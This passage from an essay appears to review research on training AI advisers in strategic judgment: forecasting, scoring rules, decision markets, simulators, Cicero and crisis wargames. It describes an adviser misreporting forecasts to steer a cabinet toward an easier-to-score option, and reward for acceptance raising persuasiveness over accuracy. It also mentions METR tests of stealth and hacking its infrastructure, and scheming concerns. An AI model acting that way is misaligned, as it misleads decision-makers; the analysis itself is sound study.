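Even a well-weighed plan achieves little if the people who have to carry it out don't believe in it. The economist Joshua Gans builds this into a formal model. Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, adopts Eric Van den Steen's definition of strategy as "the smallest set of choices to optimally guide other choices". In the model, a project consists of several decisions, each in the hands of a different manager. The revenue from decision *k* is

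R_k = α_k · 1(d_k = T_k) + Σ γ_kl · 1((d_k, d_l) ∈ T_kl), summed over the other decisions *l*

Here d_k is the manager's choice, T_k is the choice that would be right in isolation, and α_k is the value of making that choice. T_kl is the set of pairs of choices that fit together, and γ_kl is the value of a fitting pair. The function 1(·) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

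Suppose the foreign ministry chooses what kind of cap to propose and the intelligence agency chooses how to inspect for it. Each choice is worth 10 if it is the best one in isolation, and a pair that fits together is worth another 30. If the two best choices don't fit together, making them both yields 20. Replacing one of them with a choice that fits the other yields 40. An adviser that had learned only to get each answer right separately would recommend the plan worth 20.

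The managers in Gans's model can also disagree with the strategist when everyone has the same information. A strategist can persuade them by being credible, or can take formal control of the key decisions, which is most valuable when the strategist has the least credibility. Gans presumes that AI is strongest where data are plentiful. People can also check its record there, so that is where it needs the least authority. Gans's plain-language version, *AI as strategist* (2026), gives the example of a retailer whose store managers adopt an AI's stocking plans because they can see that its forecasts work. It is harder to demonstrate whether the brand will suit the culture of a new region, and Gans expects people to trust a human strategist more on that question.

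Gans calls his picture of AI a caricature and the whole exercise a thought experiment, so the paper isn't evidence that AI advisers are bad at winning agreement. His point about how decisions fit together doesn't depend on the caricature. It is an argument against any training scheme that scores each recommendation in isolation, though a developer could partly address it by scoring complete plans for consistency.

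Authority is a less convincing addition to the list, because the cabinet has the authority and the adviser can treat a reluctant ministry as one more actor to model. Training an adviser to win agreement is also risky. If developers reward it whenever officials accept its advice, it can raise its score by becoming more persuasive without being right more often. Training on whole decisions has the same problem if the score depends on acceptance.

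### Whether general training is enough

Strategic skill might not need special training. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Wei Dai (2026) considers how hard this skill would be to improve. He hopes that sufficiently competent AIs would see the danger of recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build ever more capable successors, and help people arrange a pause. He prefers this to AIs refusing such work on their own, partly because companies could probably train the refusals away.

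Dai had previously focused on making AIs better at philosophy. He notes that high-level strategy, like philosophy, gets little or no feedback from reality, and training has to rely on human evaluations. But he thinks strategy may be significantly easier to train than philosophy, because people have a clearer idea of what they are aiming for. It is also continuous with low- and mid-level strategy, which are easier to train. A model might learn to win board games, then negotiate supply contracts, then plan product launches, and finally advise on treaties.

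Dai gives no evidence that skill transfers all the way up such a ladder, and there is a reason to doubt that it does. Board game players, at the bottom, are given the aim and the legal moves, so they never practice working out what to aim for or thinking of possible moves. The cabinet, at the top, has to do both.

One commenter on the post is more optimistic and expects strategic competence to "largely track general model capabilities". They would reserve deliberate effort for validation, auditing and institutions, so that many parties could trust an AI's reasoning. Another thinks an AI would need only better general reasoning to recommend slowing down. A third worries that companies will use reinforcement learning to bias their models against accurate assessments of the risks of more capable AI. If that happened, a model could become more capable in general but give worse advice on the question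 Dai cares about most.

Greenblatt and Stastny want AIs to develop strategic skill before the skills that would help them scheme. If the tracking claim is right and strategic skill simply rises with general capability, developers have no way to get it early, which is a problem for safety.

Evidence from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, shows that AI agents' strategic judgment has so far lagged behind their software skills. For its Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), when progress was easy to verify, AI agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or modelling an adversary. METR drew on six benchmarks,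 information from the companies about how they used agents, and eight open-ended challenges, which included hacking METR's own infrastructure.

The gap was still there in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's evaluation of public models. METR's best-known measure rates a model by how long people need for the tasks it can complete. The length of those tasks had been doubling every four months. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

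These results count against the idea that judgment keeps up with coding, but they don't rule out the weaker claim that it improves too, but lags behind. Models might be getting better quickly at designing evaluations without yet having produced one that METR's staff would use. To find out, METR would need to give the same judgment tasks to several generations of models and grade the results on a finer scale than useful or not useful. The grades would still be proxy feedback, because they would be the opinions of METR's staff.

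The lag may soon become easier to measure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a METR team studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and Lorica cautions that it may not apply to more complex work. If judgment tracks general capability, it should be improving faster too, but if it depends on training that companies apply mainly to coding and mathematics, the lag should grow.

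### Where the two cases part

Much of the disagreement is about whether each component can be scored reliably on its own. Forecasts can be when events settle the question. Framing is the hardest to score, because the only available judge of whether an adviser asked the right questions is usually someone with their own view of what those questions were. A score for the final outcome reflects everything that went into the decision, including parts that nobody thought to list, but it also reflects luck. Simulations can provide enough decisions to average out the luck, but their scores are only as accurate as the simulator.

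Both approaches also rely on transfer. Separately trained skills must still work inside a full decision, where the framing may be new, and the coherence experiments show that this can fail even for a simple calculation. Skills learned on whole decisions in games or simulations must still work in real decisions. A developer could compare the approaches by training an adviser with each, using the same amount of computation, and testing both on kinds of decision that neither encountered in training.

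The remaining difference is about weaknesses that training fails to remove. If Spetzler and colleagues are right that a decision is only as good as its weakest element, a developer should work on the weakest one. Greenblatt and Stastny expect strengths to make up for some weaknesses, and training on whole decisions gives an adviser a chance to learn how. An adviser that is bad at reading foreign leaders might learn to recommend moves that work whatever those leaders intend, such as starting with inspections and agreeing on a cap later. Parts trained separately would not learn this unless the developer also trained the step that combines them.

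## Forecasting: the part with the clearest feedback, and its limit at choices not made

Forecasting is the easiest part of strategic judgment to train separately, because developers can check many forecasts against what happened. But if a cabinet considers four courses of action and takes one, no one can check its adviser's forecasts about what the other three would have led to.

### Why honest probabilities score best

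The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − y)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Suppose an adviser believes that the rival has a 30% chance of signing the cap. If it reports 30%, it scores 0.49 when the rival signs and 0.09 when the rival refuses, so it expects 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Reporting 10% gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25, and reporting 50% gives 0.25 too. In general, a forecaster who believes *q* and reports *p* expects a score of

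(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term is the same whatever the forecaster reports, and the first is zero only when the report matches the belief.

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Some natural-looking rules aren't proper. If a developer penalised the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed an event was 30% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 30% but only 0.30 for reporting 0%. A model trained on that score would learn to forecast 0% for every unlikely event.

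### Where AI forecasters stand

On questions that resolve within weeks or months, AI systems have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters. ForecastBench mixes questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, with questions generated from data such as share prices. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Overall, there was no evidence that its accuracy differed from theirs (p = 0.41).

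The comparison is indirect. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, and according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the original human sample and the latest models have no questions in common, so the institute has to adjust scores for question difficulty. *Not So Fast*, a rebuttal from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, emphasizes this problem. Forecasters can also copy the current price on market questions, since they can see it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, counted 527 forecasters on the benchmark by August, of whom 442 scored worse than the price. None beat the price after a correction for the number of tests.

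Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has people and bots answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the latest round, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is indistinguishable from luck (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Most of the questions are short-range. Two typical examples from the spring round, according to Metaculus, were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before mid-March.

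A third benchmark, Prophet Arena, scores models on live market questions. Gu and colleagues, some of whom helped create it, report that several AI agents have forecast more accurately than the market on leaderboards that turn forecasts into trades, but every agent lost money. Someone who acts on a forecast also has to decide how much to stake on it.

Developers train forecasters with reinforcement learning on questions that have already resolved. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian et al., 2026) used 2,113 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, each with a cutoff date 7 to 90 days before the answer was known. A small open model searched the web through filters meant to remove anything published after the cutoff, then submitted a probability p. Its reward was 1 − (p − y)², where y was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Earlier projects had given the model a fixed set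 of news, so it never learned what to look for. Training reduced the gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual success rate by 31%. On held-out questions, the model narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.5, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so neither model did well. The market price, which the researchers had hidden from both models, scored 0.189.

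Forecasts like these do well on most of the five tests for verifiable feedback. Events settle each question, usually within months, and the score reflects the forecast but not the rest of the advice. The questions are less independent than their number suggests, because about a third of the Polymarket questions concerned cryptocurrency and finance, where one market crash can settle dozens at once. A high score may not require skill if the model can see the market price. When Afifi and colleagues revealed it, every model converged on it and none reliably beat it.

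### Conditional and causal questions

Strategists, however, mostly need conditional forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts, and the institute is working on a better measurement.

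Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose the rival signs half the offers it receives during a thaw in relations and a tenth of those it receives during a freeze, and the cabinet makes 80% of its offers during thaws. The rival then signs 42% of all offers. A forecaster who can't see the state of relations should answer 42% when asked how likely the rival is to sign if the cabinet makes an offer, because the offer itself suggests a thaw. But making an offer won't thaw frozen relations, so during a freeze the cabinet needs the causal figure, which is 10%.

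One remedy Alexander describes is to ask an AI for a separate forecast under every combination of the other relevant facts. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI. At least one company tries something similar, though no study has measured how well it works. The method would also miss any relevant fact that nobody thought to include.

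### Rewarding honesty about options not taken

Scoring only the option the cabinet takes gives the adviser a reason to lie. Suppose the cabinet can offer the cap now or begin with inspections, and will choose whichever has the higher forecast chance of producing a working agreement within two years. The adviser believes the chances are 50% for the offer and 20% for inspections. If it reports those numbers, the cabinet makes the offer and the adviser expects a Brier score of 0.25. If it understates the offer's chance as 10%, and still reports 20% for inspections, the cabinet begins with inspections and the adviser expects a score of 0.16. Lower Brier scores are better, so the adviser improves its expected score by steering the cabinet to the worse option, whose outcome is easier to predict.

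Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem in decision markets, where traders forecast the result of each option and the forecasts determine the choice. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm's *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) showed that if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast, rewarding traders based on outcomes can't make honest forecasts of every option strictly their best strategy.

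Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, showed how to restore honesty by choosing partly at random. The decision-maker gives each option *a* some probability π_a of being taken, which may be small but can't be zero. If the lottery picks *a*, the adviser's score is

(p_a − y)² / π_a

and its forecasts for the other options score nothing. The adviser therefore faces the penalty for option *a* with probability π_a, but the penalty is 1/π_a times as large. The two cancel, so its expected total is the sum of the ordinary Brier scores it would get if the cabinet could try every option. In the example, honesty now gives 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41 and the lie gives 0.41 + 0.16 = 0.57. Steering the cabinet no longer helps, because the probabilities of the options drop out of the sum.

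This makes the score noisy when an option is unlikely. Suppose the government is considering limiting its own companies for six months, and the cabinet has a 5% chance of choosing that option. The adviser correctly gives the rival a 30% chance of following. If the lottery picks the option, the score is multiplied by 20, giving 9.8 if the rival follows and 1.8 if it doesn't. In the other 95% of cases, the score for this forecast is zero. The average is still 0.21, but the standard deviation is about 1.23, compared with 0.18 if the cabinet always took the option.

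That noise makes learning slow. A developer would need about 165 cases to tell a forecaster who correctly says 30% about such options from one who says 50%, if the cabinet always took the option and the error rates were the same as in the earlier calculation about rare decisions. If the cabinet took the option with a probability of 0.05, the developer would need about 3,440 decisions, or 344 years at ten decisions a year. Capping the multiplier at 5 would reduce the noise, but the option would then get a quarter of its proper weight, and the adviser could again gain by steering.

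The cabinet also has to carry out options it thinks are bad. Suppose one of them is an ultimatum that it values at −1,000 because of the risk of war. Choosing it one time in twenty loses 50 on average, more than twice the 23 that the cap offer was worth in the first version of that example. Lowering the probability to one in a thousand reduces the average loss to 1 but raises the multiplier to 1,000. If the lottery did pick the ultimatum, the cabinet would surely draw again, and an adviser that expected this would have no reason to be honest about ultimatums.

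The method is much better suited to small, reversible choices, such as which of two prices a shop tries this week. Randomising those choices also separates their effects from the circumstances that would otherwise influence them, as warm relations influence whether countries sign a treaty. A developer could collect many thousands of such cases, then hope that skill at forecasting the effects of a price change carries over to treaties.

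### Replaying the same moment

In a simulator, a developer can go back and try an option that nobody took. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) do this with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game based on Civilization. They pause a game between computer-controlled civilizations at turn 60 and give the model a written report on each civilization's cities, technology, treasury and diplomacy. They then copy the saved game, change one thing and continue playing. In the pilots, they either switched a civilization's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. They ask the model to forecast what will follow and check its forecast against what happens in the edited game.

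This lets the researchers separate P(Y | X), the chance of an outcome in games where X happened to occur, from P(Y | do(X)), its chance when somebody makes X happen. These two probabilities differed in the thaw example. The pilot results are limited, and Lee and colleagues call the pilots demonstrations. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.165 with conditional wording that described no real change, much the same as its 0.169 without that wording. Its score was 0.360 on questions about a real switch to a republic.

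The November version, from Lee, Merrill and colleagues' *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), removes another source of noise. The researchers play each paused world forward 1,000 times with different random numbers and count how often an event occurs. They can then score a forecast against the event's probability, using only the (p − q)² term of the earlier formula, where *q* is now the event's true frequency. A model that gives a 30% forecast for an event with a 30% chance gets a perfect score whether or not the event happens.

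In Freeciv, each of the 24 models tested made a forecast, learned one true fact about what happened after the pause, and forecast again. When the fact changed the event's probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged the size of the change so badly that none beat a baseline that ignored the fact and used the event's frequency in other games. An adviser like this would know that offering inspections makes a signature more likely, but could be far off on how much. The cabinet needs that estimate to decide whether inspections are worth offering.

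To test forecasts of deliberate interventions, the November version uses a simulated epidemic among 5,000 people instead of edited games. On day 21, a vaccine reaches 25%, 50% or 90% of them, and the model forecasts new infections. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. But without vaccination, only 7 of 24 beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used only the model's own report. *CivWorldBench*, also built on Freeciv, similarly found that models that make strong ordinary forecasts do not reliably predict the effects of interventions.

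There is some evidence that models' performance in the simulated worlds tracks their performance on real forecasting questions. Their rankings across the three simulators correlate at 0.90 with Metaculus's leaderboard and 0.86 with Prophet Arena's, though only at 0.37 with ForecastBench's. Much of this may reflect general ability, since none of the three correlations is clearly different from zero after adjusting for it. The 75th percentile forecasts were also too low in both simulated and real settings. Outcomes should exceed them about a quarter of the time, but did so 56% of the time in Freeciv at 150 turns ahead and 82% of the time in historical records of American measles outbreaks at 20 weeks ahead.

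Fixing a flaw in the game may not fix it elsewhere, even if the same flaw appears in both places. Lee and colleagues suggest training models on simulated worlds but say that transfer to real forecasting "remains to be tested". A model could learn how Freeciv's code treats republics without learning anything about real governments. The game's opponents also follow fixed rules, whereas a rival state could notice that the cabinet relies on an AI adviser and adjust its behaviour. One way to test transfer would be to train a model on replayed interventions and then have it forecast the unpublished results of real randomised trials.

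### Strategic foresight and structural change

In business strategy research, strategic foresight is the ability to predict how strategic choices turn out. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, an experiment published in Strategy Science, had 348 participants judge which of two startups would be more successful. Using a language model did not improve their foresight, and time pressure made no significant difference either. The model also increased information overload and reduced people's sense that the analysis was their own. The experiment tested people assisted by the model, so it provides little evidence about how well the model would have predicted alone. It does suggest that a decision-maker can fail to benefit from an adviser's good forecast.

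The paper identifies only two earlier studies of language models in strategic decisions. Doshi and colleagues compared language models' pooled evaluations of 60 business models with those of human experts, and Csaszar and colleagues had language models generate and evaluate plans for new companies. Pooling many evaluations gave encouraging results, but individual models could be unreliable and biased, and a cabinet that asks one model once does not get the benefit of pooling.

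Startups and car deliveries mostly involve a world that works as it did last year, but AI has been changing faster. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of forecasts about AI. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies were already at $100 billion by July. On at least one question, AI forecasters did no better than humans. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters of both kinds gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, that year. In September, OpenAI published an AI-generated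 solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

Putting extra weight on the status quo, a habit that helps on short-term questions, may be partly to blame. In the standard prompt for its own bots, Metaculus tells them that good forecasters do this because the world usually changes slowly. That is sound advice about whether a government will fall by March, and training on thousands of such questions would reinforce it. But the resulting model might be slow to recognise a period in which the status quo was itself rapid change. Todd attributes many of his own misses to something similar. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one.

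Todd's results are weaker evidence than the number of missed forecasts suggests, because most of those forecasts depended on whether that acceleration continued. Someone who always expected rapid change would have seemed an excellent forecaster over these 18 months without having better judgment. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far. Expertise did not guarantee accurate forecasts. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median predicted date for AI solving a problem like those with Millennium Prizes was about 2054.

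Games offer many more cases of sudden change. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a companion study to ForecastBench-Sim, examines forecasts of Freeciv worlds with wars, conquests and changes of regime. When the model forecast civilizations' treasuries 180 or more turns ahead, about half ended up below a level it had given them only a 10% chance of falling below. According to the study's subtitle, more capable models forecast worse "when it matters most". In the November version of ForecastBench-Sim, however, more capable models generally scored better. Both could be true if collapses are too rare to affect the average much. An adviser could then become more dangerous to rely on in a crisis even as its average score improved.

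### Forecasting the cap offer

With the original payoffs, the offer is worth making if the chance that the rival will sign is above about 9%, so the cabinet doesn't need a very precise forecast. An adviser that estimates 60% when the true chance is 30% still recommends the right action. Precision matters more near the threshold, so a developer could give more weight to training questions whose probabilities fall there.

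The adviser may not get even that close, because a signature depends on politics. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with good records on AI earned them mainly on technical progress, and that their predictions about politics and geopolitics held up much less well. If the cabinet makes the offer, it may have an answer within months, but that is only one case, and the cabinet will never learn what would have happened had it begun with inspections. Nor can it sensibly make the choice by lottery. A developer can still score the adviser on related questions that resolve regardless of what the cabinet does, such as whether the rival will accept inspectors under some other treaty.

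The more important forecast may be how likely the rival is to cheat after signing. Suppose *c* is the chance that it would cheat undetected, and the cabinet values a cap that the rival secretly breaks at −80. With a 30% chance of a signature, the offer is then worth 23 − 54*c*, so the cabinet should make it only if *c* is below about 43%. Even if the cabinet makes the offer and the rival signs, nobody can score this forecast, because undetected cheating looks the same as compliance. A defector might reveal the truth years later, but until then the estimate's reliability depends on how well the adviser understands the rival's leaders.

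## Modelling other actors: behaviour can be checked, intentions mostly cannot

Understanding the rival's leaders involves three tasks. The adviser has to predict what they will do, such as whether they will build another data centre this year. It has to infer what they believe and want, such as whether they fear an accident or only falling behind. It also has to predict how they would respond to a particular move by the cabinet, such as an offer to begin with inspections.

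Developers can score predictions of behaviour like any other forecast, because events show whether they were right. They can score a prediction of how another actor would respond to a cabinet's move only if the cabinet makes that move, as with any conditional forecast. Beliefs and aims are much harder to check. Researchers can question volunteers about their thinking, or build a game whose characters have recorded traits, but nobody can look up what a foreign leader wants. Skill at predicting behaviour doesn't guarantee skill at inferring beliefs and aims. In *CivWorldBench*, models that forecast well were not consistently good at inferring hidden traits.

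### Cicero, a negotiator built from parts

Meta's Cicero, from 2022, was a strategic agent built from separately trained parts. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs and then all move at once. Their promises are not binding.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes the first part of Cicero, an intent model that predicted two players' moves from the board and their conversation. Meta's team had 40,408 online games with dialogue, containing nearly 13 million messages. Players often lie, so the team trained the intent model only on cases where an automatic lie detector classified a player as honest about their orders. The team then used the model to label every message with the moves that message implied. On a small test set, the labels matched the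 messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method. The team could check these intents because each was only a set of planned moves. The aim behind the moves was already known, because every Diplomacy player wants to control the map.

The second part was a planner, which predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's own. A model that only imitated people could pick up misleading associations between what players said and what they did. A model that assumed everyone played for maximum advantage would have expected moves that people rarely make. The planner therefore assumed that each player tries to maximise

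u(π) − λ × D_KL(π ‖ τ)

Here π is the player's policy, which gives each possible move a probability, and u(π) is its expected value given how the others play. τ is the imitation model's forecast of human play after the same conversation. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets how heavily that departure is penalised. If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best π gives each move *a* a probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the move's expected value.

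Suppose the imitation model gives an ally a 20% chance of attacking, and an attack would gain the ally one point. The planner then predicts a 22% chance of attack with λ = 10, 40% with λ = 1, and 93% with λ = 0.25. Cicero's planner gave a promise less weight when breaking it would benefit the other player, without explicitly judging during play whether a message was a lie.

The third part wrote the messages. Its inputs included Cicero's planned move and a move by the recipient that would help Cicero, chosen from those the recipient was likely to consider. Experts judged 93% of these messages consistent with the plan, against 76% for a language model given neither the plan nor the board. Basing messages on the real plan made Cicero largely honest, but it could also reveal a planned attack to the victim.

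Filters caught some of the mistakes. Sixteen classifiers together detected 83% of nonsensical messages in a small test. Another filter caught 65% of messages that contradicted the planned moves, while discarding 24% of all messages. A third filter discarded messages that would lower Cicero's expected result. Experts preferred the messages it accepted to those it rejected 62% of the time.

Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. This is good evidence that separately trained parts can work together, at least when the rules define the moves and the final score is clear. But negotiations lasted only five minutes a turn, and Cicero modelled only how a message would affect moves in the current turn.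 A government negotiating a treaty would also have to consider how a message might affect the relationship later.

Meta's team also found that training an agent only against copies of itself was not enough. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, suitable self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Self-play has no such guarantee when players need allies. An earlier self-play agent was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly among several humans, because its play didn't fit what human allies expected. An adviser that practised arms control against copies of itself could similarly learn to treat some gesture as a sign of goodwill when a real government would read it as a threat, and the error would not show up in its practice scores.

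In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) used Diplomacy to test how emotion affects a model's decisions. They turned episodes from games without dialogue into short written dilemmas, then altered the internal activations of small language models to induce states such as anger and fear. The models' choices shifted, but often unstably, and sometimes in the opposite direction to people's. A small model playing an angry foreign leader could therefore be a poor guide to how anger would affect that leader's choices.

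### Predicting people in general and in particular

Researchers have had more success at predicting the choices of ordinary people, who are available in large numbers. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues trained Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama language model, on data from 160 psychology experiments. The data covered 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices, and the researchers kept a tenth of the participants in each experiment for testing. Centaur's average negative log-likelihood on those participants' choices was 0.44, equivalent to giving each choice they made a probability of about 64%. The equivalent probabilities were 56% for the original Llama and 57% for specialised psychological models.

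In an experiment with four economic games, Centaur also predicted human players' moves correctly 64% of the time, but those of an artificial player with matching statistics only 35% of the time. People, too, are better at predicting human players than artificial ones. If the rival's leaders relied heavily on an AI to choose their moves, an adviser trained on human behaviour might predict those moves badly.

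Predicting the next choice is easier than simulating a whole course of action. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with two slot machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%, with the odds reversing after 50 rounds. Centaur was better than Llama at predicting the next choice from the choices so far, but when it had to play the whole task by itself, some runs never switched machines. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur played like humans when it ran on its own choices, but Namazova and colleagues found that it missed important features of human behaviour even in one of the same tasks.

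A rule predicting that people will repeat their last choice can score reasonably well and still miss when they change it. A forecast that a rival will comply with a treaty this month because it complied last month has the same weakness. It could be right for years and still fail in the month the rival stops complying, which is the month that matters to the cabinet.

The rival's leaders are also individuals. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate each of 1,052 American adults. The participants spoke with an AI interviewer for about two hours each and completed surveys, experiments and economic games with real money. In the study's current version, Claude Opus 5.5 predicts a person's withheld answers from what they said.

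Given both interviews and surveys, the model correctly predicted 72.8% of answers to the General Social Survey. With demographic information alone, it predicted 60.4%, barely better than the 59.3% from always guessing the most common answer. Participants who retook the survey two weeks later repeated 79.5% of their own answers. With both interviews and surveys, the model therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between 59.3% and 79.5%.

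In the economic games, however, the simulations based on interviews and surveys did no better than guessing the group's average choice for everyone. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average error was 0.29, compared with 0.28 for the group average, and people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The simulated people behaved more like rational earners than the real ones did. This result matters more to the cabinet than the survey result, because the cabinet needs to know what leaders will do when something is at stake. The cabinet also has much less information about them, since no rival leader will sit for a frank two-hour interview, and speeches are written to influence whoever hears them.

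Park and colleagues also simulated five experiments that compare people under different conditions. The simulations ranked the effects by size almost correctly (r = 0.92), but the median effect was 4.9 times too large. Lee and colleagues found a similar weakness in simulated worlds, where models usually predicted the direction of a change correctly but not its size. An adviser that overestimated effects in this way would exaggerate what a concession could achieve.

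### Experts and models in simulated crises

Wargames come closer to the cabinet's problem, though they test different things. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised the American president in a fictional confrontation with China near Taiwan and could choose from 21 actions. The models simulated whole teams playing the same game. For 16 of the actions, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The game had no best answer, so the comparison measured how closely the models resembled the experts, not how good their decisions were.

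Making the simulated players all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what the teams did, which is a more worrying result for modelling leaders. The models are now several generations old, but the test takes little effort, and developers could repeat it on any model before using it to play a foreign leader.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Actions were rated on a scale that went up to 1,000, for all-out nuclear war. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149.

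Despite those averages, some forecasts were disastrously wrong in games with a deadline. In one, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, sometimes doing less than it had threatened. Gemini cited this record of empty threats and predicted conventional mobilisation, but on turn 19 GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, which the game's random accidents turned into all-out war. In another game, Gemini noted that the same record might hide a coming strike, but still forecast only a threat. Claude also built trust by usually doing what it announced when the stakes were low, then went further than it had announced once the crisis turned nuclear.

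Payne interprets GPT-5.2's change in behaviour as exploiting a reputation for restraint, but the model may have changed because it was about to lose. Either way, an opponent that had learned from its earlier conduct would have been surprised. The study can't isolate the cause because the sample is small and the scenarios varied along with the deadlines. The models were also predicting other models, whose habits may not resemble those of national leaders.

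The simulation recorded each model's private explanation for its action, so another model's inferences about its intentions can be compared with that explanation. GPT-5.2, for example, attributed Claude's habit of exceeding its announcements to poor self-control, while Claude's own notes described deliberate escalation. But this comparison may not show whether the inference was right, because an explanation can accompany a decision without having caused it. An adviser trained to match such explanations would learn what models write about their choices, which may be a poor guide to why they made them.

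### Predicting the response to one's own move

The cabinet most needs to know how the rival would respond to each move the cabinet might make. Researchers have rarely tested such predictions on people. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, classified the main evaluations in 106 works on modelling other agents. Forty measured whether a system achieved its objective, 32 predicted what followed actions in recorded data, and 25 inferred what another agent currently thought or felt. In the other nine, a system or experimenter chose an action and a real person responded, but only two of these properly scored a forecast of the response.

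One of the two was about a tutoring game, and the other was about people's trust in a robot. A further check of every experiment in 25 papers on language models found no such test. Both positive cases turned up only in a late, targeted search, so the audit may have missed others.

Jiang and Wang propose a simple experiment. At a turn chosen in advance, a negotiating system would forecast how likely the other person is to accept after each of two messages, one conceding an item and the other repeating the offer with a justification. A coin toss would decide which message to send. To pass, the system's forecasts would have to be more accurate than those of two other models, one given only the conversation and the other given only each message's average acceptance rate.

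A company could run thousands of these negotiations at little risk, which would provide verifiable feedback on a skill the cabinet needs. But better predictions might not produce better decisions. In the tutoring study, predictions of learners' behaviour improved while the teaching policy chosen using those predictions earned a lower reward.

Recent work on "social world models", which predict how people's beliefs or behaviour change after an event, mostly uses feedback that is easier to obtain. *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to predict how prices on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket move after news. The training data did not label which story moved a price, so a larger model identified the likely cause of each change in hindsight.

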